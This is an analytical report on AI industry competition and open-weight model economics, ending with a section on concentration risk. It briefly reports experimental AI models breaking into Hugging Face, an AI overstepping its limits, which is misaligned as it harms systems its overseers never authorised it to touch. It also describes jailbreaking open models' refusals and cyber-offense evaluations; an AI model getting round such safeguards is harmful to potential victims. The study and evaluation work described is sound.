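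The evidence of foreclosure is still strong. The same interface had carried other companies' assistants before the ban, and Meta AI stayed when they left. If strain on the system were the problem, Meta could have limited the number of messages or charged what they cost to carry. Its best argument is that WhatsApp isn't essential. ChatGPT became huge mostly through its own app and website, and the order gives it free access too. But a small company has fewer other ways to reach people. Interaction, the startup behind Poke, told reporters it was "very happy" with the decision. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) notes that Meta had released an AI agent for businesses on WhatsApp days before the decision.

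### Buying or hiring away challengers

When OpenAI's deal for Windsurf collapsed, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the startup's technology and hired its chief executive and part of its research team. Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection, a chatbot developer, in March 2024. Britain's competition regulator decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger but allowed it because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a startup that designs competing AI chips, and hired its founder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told employees that Nvidia was not acquiring Groq.

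The buyers say they want the people and the technology, and the sums they pay make that believable. A licence can also leave the technology available to others. But a startup that has lost its founders and best researchers may be unable to compete, even if it still exists as a company. These deals may also escape the review an ordinary takeover would receive.

SpaceX's agreement to buy Cursor looks less like suppression. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, would gain a popular coding product with paying customers, and Cursor would gain access to vast computing power. Together they could compete more strongly with OpenAI and Anthropic than either could alone, but the deal would also leave one fewer large coding company that is independent of the model developers.

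### What happened when Bell gave up its patents

The Bell telephone system offers a rare test of what happens when startups get free access to an incumbent's technology but not to its market. Bell's telephone companies bought nearly all their equipment from a sister company, and in 1949 the US government sued Bell's owner, AT&T, for excluding other equipment makers. The 1956 settlement left this arrangement in place, but it made Bell license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents without royalties and kept it out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

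*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared how often later inventors cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents owned by others. Citations of Bell's patents by other companies rose by about 17 percent in the first five years, mostly because of young and small companies. However, the paper found no effect in telecommunications equipment. A small company could now use Bell's technology to build a better telephone switch, but Bell was still almost the only possible customer.

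This result supports Azoulay and colleagues' argument. Free technology led to more invention where newcomers could reach customers, but had no measurable effect where the incumbent blocked them. By analogy, open weights should help a startup making an invoice app more than one making an assistant that needs WhatsApp.

Unlike a release of open models, the settlement also stopped Bell from entering other industries. A company that used Bell's patents to make industrial controls, for example, did not have to worry that Bell would become a competitor. Today's model developers face no similar restriction. Part of the rise in invention may have come from that protection, in which case open weights alone would increase invention less. Citations measure invention, and the number of successful new companies may have risen less.

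### The kill zone and killer acquisitions

Investors use the term *kill zone* for markets so close to a large platform that they don't think startups there are worth funding. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) explains how the chance of a sale to the platform could discourage investors, though one would expect it to attract them. A new social network, for example, needs early users who will take the trouble to switch. If they expect Facebook to buy the network and add its best features, they can wait and get those features without switching. The startup then attracts fewer users, which makes it worth less to Facebook and to investors.

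To test this, they examined nine large acquisitions of software companies by Facebook and Google. In the three years after an acquisition, venture investment in similar startups fell by more than 40 percent relative to the rest of the software industry, and the number of deals fell by more than 20 percent. Nine cases are too few to settle the matter, and the acquisitions may not have caused the declines. Platforms tend to buy the leading company in a new market, and investors may lose interest in its competitors once a leader emerges, whoever owns it. Prado and Bauer (2022), in *Big Tech Platform Acquisitions of Start-ups and Venture Capital Funding for Innovation*, studied several hundred acquisitions and found that funding for similar startups rose for a while afterwards.

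The theory fits some AI products better than others. A plumber choosing an invoice app doesn't care how many other plumbers use it and can switch easily, so he has little reason to wait for a takeover. The theory is more relevant to an assistant that people use to talk to each other, or one that becomes more useful as it stores more information about them.

A *killer acquisition* is the purchase of a company to end a project that threatens the buyer's own. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for them among drug companies, because public records show whether work on a drug continues. Acquired projects were about 23 percent less likely to continue when the buyer already sold a similar drug. They estimate that 5 to 7 percent of the acquisitions in their data were killer acquisitions. A suspiciously large number of the deals with overlapping drugs were just below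 the size at which the buyer had to notify the competition authorities.

Most acquisitions, even in this study, were not meant to kill a project. We would also need new evidence to apply the figure to AI, because an incumbent can have years of patent protection to defend on a drug but not on a coding tool. It is also harder to tell why a software project ended. If Google hires the people behind a product and the product then disappears, Google may have wanted them for other work.

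### Evidence that incumbents can help

A platform owner's entry into a market can be good for the companies already there. In 2015, Google launched Google Photos, which competed with photography apps on its own Android system. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018) followed 6,620 apps in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* and found that photography apps became 9.6 percent more likely to receive a major update than similar apps Google had not challenged. Users had apparently become more interested in photography apps in general. The larger and more diversified developers responded most, which is less encouraging for startups. A major update is also a sign of effort and doesn't show that the developer made money.

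Other studies are less favourable. *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) found that when Google threatened to enter Android developers' market, they improved their apps less and charged more for them. They moved some of their effort to other apps. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) studied products that independent sellers had introduced on Amazon, and found that Amazon was more likely to start selling the successful ones itself. When it did, customers paid less for shipping, but the sellers it competed with became less likely to expand.

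Google left competing photography apps in its store, whereas Meta removed competing assistants from WhatsApp. A model developer that launches a coding tool but keeps supplying Cursor on the same terms is acting more like Google. Its entry could bring new customers to the whole market, as seems to have happened with photography apps.

The prospect of being bought also encourages people to start companies. The earlier idea with a 2 percent chance of becoming a $10 million business is worth up to $200,000 to test. An additional 3 percent chance of selling the unfinished product to a larger company for $2 million raises that to $260,000. *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World* (Phillips and Zhdanov, 2017) found that venture investment increased after countries made takeovers easier. A ban on acquisitions could therefore prevent some startups that the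 buyers would not have harmed. However, founders who hope to sell may choose products that a big company would like to own over ones that would replace it.

Rivalry among model suppliers gives startups some protection too. Windsurf could offer Gemini when Anthropic reduced its access to Claude, and Google had good reason to want the business. This protection would weaken if each major supplier had its own coding tool and preferred not to help competitors. Such rivalry does little for a startup that needs access to WhatsApp, because people choose the messaging service their friends use.

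### Stifled or outcompeted?

A startup that fails after a large company enters its market may simply have had the worse product. One sign of foreclosure is that the large company treats a customer differently once that customer becomes a competitor. If a developer charges the invoice app more or delays its access to a new model, but changes nothing for a florist with the same usage, cost and technical strain can't explain the difference. The Windsurf case partly meets this test, since similar customers kept their access, but it suggests a quarrel with OpenAI rather than a general policy against coding startups.

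Giving up profit is also revealing if it makes sense only when a competitor disappears. In the invoice example, the developer was earning $4 on each plumber and chose to earn $3. Regulators can demand the internal accounts and emails that would show why. Later prices also help. If the developer charges $10 while the startup is operating and $20 after it closes, plumbers have lost the lower price as well as the startup. If it keeps charging $10 for a better app, they have probably gained.

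Suppression is hardest to detect when it deters people from founding companies at all. The studies of startups since ChatGPT make general suppression unlikely, because entry rose in the industries most exposed to AI, but it might have risen more if founders had been less afraid of their model suppliers. A better test would compare industries that AI can help equally, where a major model developer has entered some but not others. If the number of new startups fell in the industries the developer entered, and customers there saw no lower prices or better products, foreclosure would be a more likely explanation than competition.

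WhatsApp may soon provide a cleaner comparison. Rival assistants were entitled to free access to it in the EU from June 2026, while some were still shut out in Britain in December. If Luzia, Poke and new competitors grew faster in the EU than in Britain during those months, after allowing for their earlier growth and the launch of Muse, that would suggest Meta's rules had held them back. If they grew at the same rate, Meta could argue more strongly that people who want another assistant can find one outside WhatsApp.

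## Why would a company give a strong model away, and who pays for the next one?

A company that gives a model away usually earns its money from something else, such as chips, cloud computing or advertising. Some companies release weights because they are behind and need attention. China's government also supports open models for strategic reasons. Any of these motives can fade. Meta, once the best-known supplier of open models, did not release the weights of its new model in April 2026. Six months later, China drafted export controls that may limit what its companies can publish.

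### What a company gains from an open release

*Complements* are products that people use together, such as printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. In 2011 the investor Bill Gurley used this idea to explain why Google gave away the Android operating system and the Chrome browser. Google made its money from search, so it wanted every layer of software between itself and its users to be free.

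Nathan Lambert, a researcher who used to build open models at the Allen Institute, doubts that many AI companies are in Google's position. He argues in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that very few businesses have a financial reason to build open models. Meta could use a cheap model in all its apps, but it is hard to justify spending billions of dollars on a competitive model for that benefit. Lambert's one clear exception is Nvidia, which sells chips to people who build on open models and learns from them what to make next.

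Nvidia's plan to spend $26 billion on open AI over five years comes to $5.2 billion a year. If it keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs about $8.7 billion of extra sales a year to recover the money. Its revenue was $82 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026 (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*), and at that rate its sales would need to rise by less than 3 percent. Meta would have to recover such a sum mostly through advertising, which is much less closely tied to a model's release.

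A company with a large lead can charge for access to its model, whereas one that is behind has less to lose by being open, because it has little to sell and can still benefit from outsiders' improvements. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major language models on a 100-point benchmark and found that for every 10 points by which a new model beat the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly.

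Habibi's theory also predicts that medium-sized companies will be the most open. A small company has few products that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers to sell access. A company that owned nearly all the products would gain little from outsiders' work, which would be minor compared with its own. Language models are useful in so many industries that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the possible products. This may be why the largest technology companies were about 20 percent more likely than other businesses to release a model openly.

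Chinese laboratories have acted as followers. Open-weight models became prominent in China as developers hurried to catch up after the American chip controls of October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT a month later (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Lambert, who has visited several of the laboratories, thinks most would rather build the best model than be open for its own sake. They released weights to win users, attention and feedback, especially around San Francisco (Interconnects' *Kimi K3*). A company with this motive may stop releasing weights once it has caught up.

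A company can make money by selling a hosted version of a model that anyone may download. The main example in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. Moonshot and Zhipu also sell popular coding subscriptions based on open models, since most people would rather pay for a cheap, ready-made service than set one up. Thinking Machines, an American startup, released an open model called Inkling in July 2026. State of the Future's *The Once and Future Kimi* describes the release as a way for the company to find customers for Tinker, its service for adapting models.

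A developer needs enough chips to benefit from demand for its model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once it published the weights, companies with more chips could serve the customers it had turned away.

Governments can have a broader motive. In *Two Loops* (2026), the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements that attract more users. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, China's 2025 national AI plan also called for helping developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities. Lawfare compares this policy with China's earlier sales of subsidised telecom equipment, which left countries such as Ethiopia dependent on the suppliers. The comparison is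 weaker for downloaded weights, because a country can run a Qwen model on Nvidia chips and replace it later. It would be stronger if the country also bought Chinese chips, cloud services and support.

### Will companies keep releasing open models?

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025. On 8 April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, available only through Meta's apps and an API. Habibi's results would not have predicted this, because Meta had no lead to protect. Lambert's ranking that July put an updated Muse Spark below two open Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Meta may have made the change because Chinese companies were already supplying cheap models, so it no longer had to pay for them itself. Meta still supports openness in principle, or at least opposes a ban. It signed the July letter in favour of open weights, according to CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends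 on Competition and Compute*.

Other American companies have partly filled the gap. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Google offers its Gemma family, and Nvidia publishes training data and methods as well as weights for some of its Nemotron models. OpenAI and Google give away small models that run on modest hardware and keep their best ones closed. Thinking Machines' Inkling is much larger, but the company says it is not the strongest model available. The company also relied on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, to generate some of Inkling's training data.

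China has sent mixed signals. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute (CNAS 2026). Nine days later President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, then announced that it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8.

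*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed out in August that predictions of Beijing ending open releases dated back to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and that the releases had continued. *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) nevertheless predicted on 1 October that China's most powerful models would not remain freely downloadable.

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would need permission to export other listed technologies. Some transfers have required advance registration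 since the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

China's draft export rules cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through an API. They exempt technology that is already public and promise simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights. If officials apply the rules strictly, foreign startups might be able to use the next Chinese models only through an API.

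### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

A developer chooses its price and its openness together, and a rule about one can change the other. Xu and colleagues (version dated November 2026) study this with a two-period economic model. In the first period, an established developer supplies a customer, such as the invoice startup. In the second, a rival offers an equally capable AI model, and the customer decides whether to switch.

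The established developer sets a fee *f*, which can be high or low, and a level of openness *x*. Openness is a matter of degree and includes documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. The startup then decides how much work to put into adapting the model. More work makes a better app, which people use more. If *r* is the startup's revenue per unit of use and *c* measures how hard adaptation is, first-period use is

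*Q* = (1 + *x*)(*r* − *f*) / 2*c*.

A lower fee or more openness therefore leads to more use. But published tools and designs also make it easier to adapt the rival's model later. Experience has the opposite effect, because a startup that has learned the quirks of one model would lose some of that knowledge by switching. Let *k* be the strength of this learning. In the second period both developers charge the low fee and are fully open, since neither has a later competitor to worry about. The startup therefore stays with the established developer if

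*kQ* ≥ *x*.

It stays with the old model if its experience with that model saves at least as much work as the published material would save with the new one.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with *r* = 5, *c* = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. Their formulas give the following results for three values of *k*.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Developer's strategy | First fee | First openness | First-period use | Supplier in second period |
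|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Rival |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Established developer |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Established developer |

When learning is weak, the developer chooses *Harvest*. It charges a high fee, opens the model fully to encourage use, and accepts that the startup will leave. At *k* = 0.10, this earns 7.8 over the two periods. To keep the startup while charging the high fee, the developer would have to cut openness to 0.14, and it would earn only 6.8.

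At *k* = 0.20, keeping the startup is worth slightly more than letting it go, so the developer switches to *Defend*. It keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make the rival's model harder to adopt. As learning gets stronger, the developer can relax the restriction a little without losing the startup.

With still stronger learning, the developer chooses *Dominate*. A low fee encourages the startup to use the model heavily, and the experience it gains makes it reluctant to leave, so the developer can be much more open. In this example, openness falls from 1.5 to 0.32 when *k* passes 0.19, rises slowly to 0.42, and jumps to 1.14 when *k* passes 0.24.

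A developer that restricts its model may therefore fear losing customers, while a generous one may be confident that they will stay. This could also help explain why companies change course, although no one has measured *k* for Meta or any other developer. Xu and colleagues suggest giving similar teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing how much work they need to adapt that model and a competing one to new tasks.

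### When compulsory openness backfires

Suppose a government requires full openness when *k* = 0.26. The established developer had been charging 0.5 to build up the startup's experience. Under the new rule it will lose the startup even at that fee, because the published material makes the rival's model so easy to adopt. It therefore has no reason to keep the fee low and raises it to 2.5.

First-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1. The rival's easier model raises second-period use only from 13.6 to 14.1. The combined benefit to the developers, the startup and its users falls by about 3 percent. Xu and colleagues call this an *openness trap*.

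In this example, compulsory openness can backfire, but it helps over a much wider range of *k* than it hurts. It makes no difference when *k* is below 0.19, because the developer is already fully open. It increases the total benefit when *k* is between 0.19 and 0.257, and nearly triples it at *k* = 0.20. It reduces the total benefit only when *k* is between 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value possible in the model, and never by more than about 9 percent.

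The result also relies on strong assumptions. There is only one customer, which considers only its current profit, and the developer can choose between only two fees. The rival's model is just as capable and always costs the low fee. Xu and colleagues show that the trap can disappear if the startup's experience is also useful with the rival's model, if the published material does little to help the startup switch, or if there are extra computing costs. In a similar example with a high fee of 2.25, the requirement does harm at *k* = 0.26, but adding a computing cost of 0.25 per unit of use makes it beneficial. Compulsory openness may also help by bringing in a rival that would otherwise have stayed out of the market.

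For open weights, the economic model's biggest omission is that customers can run the weights themselves or move them to another host when the fee rises. The trap is therefore a better warning about rules on documentation and tools than about open weights. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's frontier AI law requires anything like full openness.

A subsidy can backfire in a similar way. If the government pays part of the startup's bill, a developer that was using Dominate may switch to Defend, restricting openness and raising its fee so much that the startup pays more than it did without the subsidy.

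### Do open models slow investment?

In July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, Dean Ball wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress. He also warned of "full AI communism". Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* identifies Ball as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. The economic argument is that strong open models reduce what the leading laboratories can charge, leaving them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also put in less money because they expect lower profits.

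Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to train and earns its developer an extra $1 billion a month until an open model matches it. The developer needs a lead of at least five months to recover the training cost. Mozilla measured a lag of about four months, which would leave the developer $1 billion short. But if cheaper AI attracted enough new customers to raise the extra earnings to $2 billion a month, the developer would make a $3 billion profit in those four months. The objection depends on both how quickly open models catch up and how much the market grows.

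Lambert agreed with Ball that open models would reduce the laboratories' profits and slow investment, but welcomed this because society would have more time to deal with new abilities and a handful of companies would make fewer of the decisions. Cheap models that businesses can adapt would also spread AI through the economy, though that takes longer. Lambert still expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the world's most valuable companies. This reply won't satisfy someone who wants the most capable models as soon as possible. Ball works for a company that sells closed models, and Lambert has spent years building open ones.

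Open models could make up for some of the lost investment by helping other people do research. Habibi combined records of AI papers with activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that language-model researchers became significantly more active after Meta released LLaMA. This suggests that open models don't simply slow progress, but LLaMA may not explain the whole increase, because ChatGPT had come out only three months earlier and interest in the subject was already growing quickly. More papers and code also don't pay for an expensive training run.

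Another part of Habibi's work supports Ball. In the theory, both small and large companies may find it profitable to develop a new model when existing open models are mediocre, but only larger companies are likely to try when those models are good. A good open model can thus help many startups build products while discouraging some from training a competing model.

### What happened after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

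Use of closed models kept growing after DeepSeek released R1. In the week of its release, OpenRouter's customers processed 0.53 trillion tokens, 0.34 trillion of them with closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Taboga reports that by late July 2026 the weekly total was 58 trillion, with 13.2 trillion from those four companies' closed models. Their use had grown nearly fortyfold, even though their share had fallen from 64 to 23 percent.

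Taboga compares this with the spread of open-source software in the 1990s. Free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for paid databases and, later, cloud computing. Companies whose main product had a free substitute could suffer, but the industry as a whole grew. However, volunteers could write much of the early free software, whereas someone has to pay for a large AI training run.

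The figures show that closed models did not lose their customers, but they don't measure profits. Closed models might have grown even faster without open competition. Most of the fall in closed models' share came in the first half of 2026, so the effect on investment may take longer to appear. OpenAI and Anthropic still raised about $217 billion in those six months, so R1 did not scare investors off. But they raised that money before Kimi K3, which came closer to their best models.

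DeepSeek reported spending only about $5.6 million on computing to train the model underlying R1, though that figure left out earlier research and some analysts doubted it. Investors apparently concluded that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between 24 and 27 January 2025. But people used much more AI as it became cheaper, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending that April to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

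Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, and the largest losses were at two other companies that make open models. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, Zhipu's shares fell 35.1 percent and MiniMax's fell 17.1 percent, while Nvidia's fell 4.6 percent. Zhipu had made the best open model available before K3. Alibaba and Tencent, which also make open models but have other large businesses, lost less than 1.5 percent. Contracts for betting on the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0 and 1.8 percent, though these trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and their prices may be unreliable.

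Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these changes. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to a broader fall in chip shares and an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Still, the pattern suggests that a strong open model may threaten other specialist developers of open models more than it threatens the leading developers of closed models. If so, each successful release could make it harder for those competitors to pay for their next model.

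Moonshot itself was in a better position. After K3 came out, it was reportedly planning to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. Its subscriptions and other recurring sales were bringing in about $300 million a year, or 1% of that valuation, so its next models will depend much more on investors' hopes than on current sales.

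## Why might early powerful systems be safer in few hands?

People who want to keep the first very powerful AI systems in few hands make four arguments. The more people who hold such a system, the more chances there are for a disaster. Nobody can recall or monitor released weights. Attackers may use a new ability before defenders have prepared for it. And developers in a close race have a reason to skip safety work. These arguments support delaying wide release better than they support permanent control. Government tests now provide some support for the arguments as they apply to cyberattacks, but there is much less evidence about biological weapons.

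### The number of holders

Suppose five laboratories hold a powerful system, and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster with it. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 10 percent. If 1,000 organisations hold the system instead and each is twenty times safer, at 0.1 percent, the chance rises to the 63 percent calculated earlier. To match the combined risk of the five laboratories, each of the 1,000 organisations would need a risk of about 0.01 percent, which is 200 times lower than one laboratory's.

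Independence means that a disaster for one holder doesn't make a disaster for another more or less likely. The holders' risks are unlikely to be independent if they all run copies of the same model, because the copies share its flaws. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a hidden defect that gives each of the thousand holders a 1 percent chance of disaster, and that without the defect the model is harmless. Each holder's risk is still 0.1 percent on average, but the chance of at least one disaster falls to about 10 percent. The expected number of disasters is still one, because there is a 10 percent chance that the model is defective, and a defective model would cause about ten disasters on average.

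Bostrom doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep each other in check. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them. Open development also makes it easier for laboratories to build on the same code, so the AIs meant to restrain a faulty one may have the same fault. If a balance among several AIs did prove useful, a single developer could build them all and match their abilities more reliably.

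The average risk can also hide large differences between holders. At the extreme, one of the thousand holders might have a 63 percent chance of causing a disaster and the other 999 no chance at all. Refusing that one holder access would remove the whole risk without affecting the others. For deliberate misuse, who has access may therefore matter more than how many people do, and only the developer of a closed model can choose its customers.

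The calculation also leaves out what the five might do on purpose. Bostrom listed a possible benefit of openness as a lower chance that a small group takes control of the future. According to the July 2026 open letter on Microsoft's website, a few closed models would also be "single points of failure", because someone could break into them or they could fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If a thief published one laboratory's weights, the number of holders would rise from five to thousands. Careful laboratories also have accidents, as when OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face.

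### Nobody can recall the weights

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer of a closed model can act against misuse by watching for suspicious requests, banning users, improving its safeguards when someone gets around them, and withdrawing the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses these options permanently.

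*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains why a developer can't recall an open model after releasing it. The developer can ask websites to stop offering the download, but existing copies still work and their owners can pass them on. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but criminals will ignore it. Some monitoring is possible when people rent the model from a hosting company, which knows what it is running and could cooperate with the developer, but not when they run it on a private machine.

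The main safeguard that comes with a model's weights is its training to refuse harmful requests. Users can often remove this with a little further training, and sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their result fits what the British government found with other open models.

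Closed models can have weak safeguards too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some developers let customers train a customised version, which can also remove the model's refusals. They warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. But the developer of a closed model, unlike that of an open one, can fix a weakness for every user at once.

Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to unlock. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) covers tests of this method on models that work with proteins. Filtering reduced the dangerous abilities and mostly preserved the useful ones, but further training could sometimes bring the dangerous ones back. Undoing filtering usually takes much more computing than undoing refusal training, so filtering might stop an amateur but only delay a well-equipped group.

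### Will defenders be ready?

An attacker needs to find only one usable flaw in a computer system, while its defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can search their own code before anyone attacks it, and they can add layers of protection in case one fails. A new AI model that finds flaws could therefore help either side. Much depends on who gets it first and how quickly defenders can fix the flaws.

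Anthropic followed this reasoning in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Their head start ended within about five months, when GLM-5.3 gave anyone a similar ability to build exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

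A short period of restricted access is most useful where repairs are fast. Suppose selected defenders get a new ability five months before attackers do. If the defenders need three months to fix their systems, they finish in time. A hospital that takes a year to replace old software is exposed for seven months. If the threat is a new virus and a vaccine takes two years, people are exposed for 19 months, and delaying attackers by another month would hardly help.

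The signatories of the July letter believe openness helps defenders. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more teams with access will find and fix more flaws. Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate its break-in, which is good evidence for the first point. A programme for selected defenders can also overlook small companies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even if everything went as well as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Bostrom had made a more general version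 of this argument in 2017. If a destructive organism becomes cheap to make and very expensive to protect against, a release becomes harder to avoid as more independent groups become able to make it.

The two sides rely on examples from different fields, and each may be right about its own. A software company can copy a fix to millions of machines, while a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to people one at a time. But a biological attack, unlike a software attack, requires laboratory skill as well as instructions, and it is unclear how much of that skill AI can replace.

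### How much danger does a release add?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the total danger of a misuse is the wrong thing to measure. An open model that explains something already on Wikipedia adds nothing. What matters is *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
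2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six may still have been right, but they hadn't shown that open models made things worse. Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases. They found that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI as well. Open models added considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people. Open image models made these much easier to produce, their guardrails were easy to remove, and some could run on a phone.

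The finding about software is from February 2024 and depended on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change much as models improved. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The 2024 finding is therefore no longer a good guide to the models of late 2026, although the six steps are still useful.

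Government tests have since supplied some of the missing evidence. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking. By mid-2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as models released four months earlier, but in a simulated attack on a company's network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of a closed model released four months earlier.

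CAISI (2026) and AISI then tested Kimi K3 together. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, while Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a second test, it had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working exploits. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, but it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

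GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later. CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, according to Fasano and colleagues. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Barry used a different measure from AISI, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has widened.

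These tests show that open models are becoming more capable, but they don't measure how much harm the models cause. The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. One success in ten attempts is enough for a criminal if nobody notices the failures, but a real security team might notice the first failed attempt.

How dangerous an open model looks also depends on what it is compared with. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal who can't get past those safeguards can't use that ability. For him, the relevant comparison is with the best open model already available. By that standard, Kimi K3 was a clear step up from GLM-5.2, even though it was far behind the closed models. But comparing each release only with the previous one can mislead too. If every new model adds 10 percent to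 what attackers can do, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases multiply the total by 2.6.

The evidence on biology is weaker. Before releasing its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level for biology. Testing a modified version makes sense because attackers can modify an open model too. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and much stronger open models have appeared since. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far such tests fall short of estimating real-world danger. The methods are also unsettled, and NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft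 guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

Kapoor and colleagues also note that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of. They left out the possibility that an AI escapes human control altogether. For people who worry mainly about that, the argument about racing is the most important one.

### How openness could tighten the race

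By "openness", Bostrom mostly meant the prompt publication of code and research. He thought nearly any increase in openness was desirable in the near term, because software costs almost nothing to copy and more people would benefit sooner. He was less sure about the next stage, because developers who can't profit from their ideas may invest less in new ones. Dean Ball later raised the same objection to open weights.

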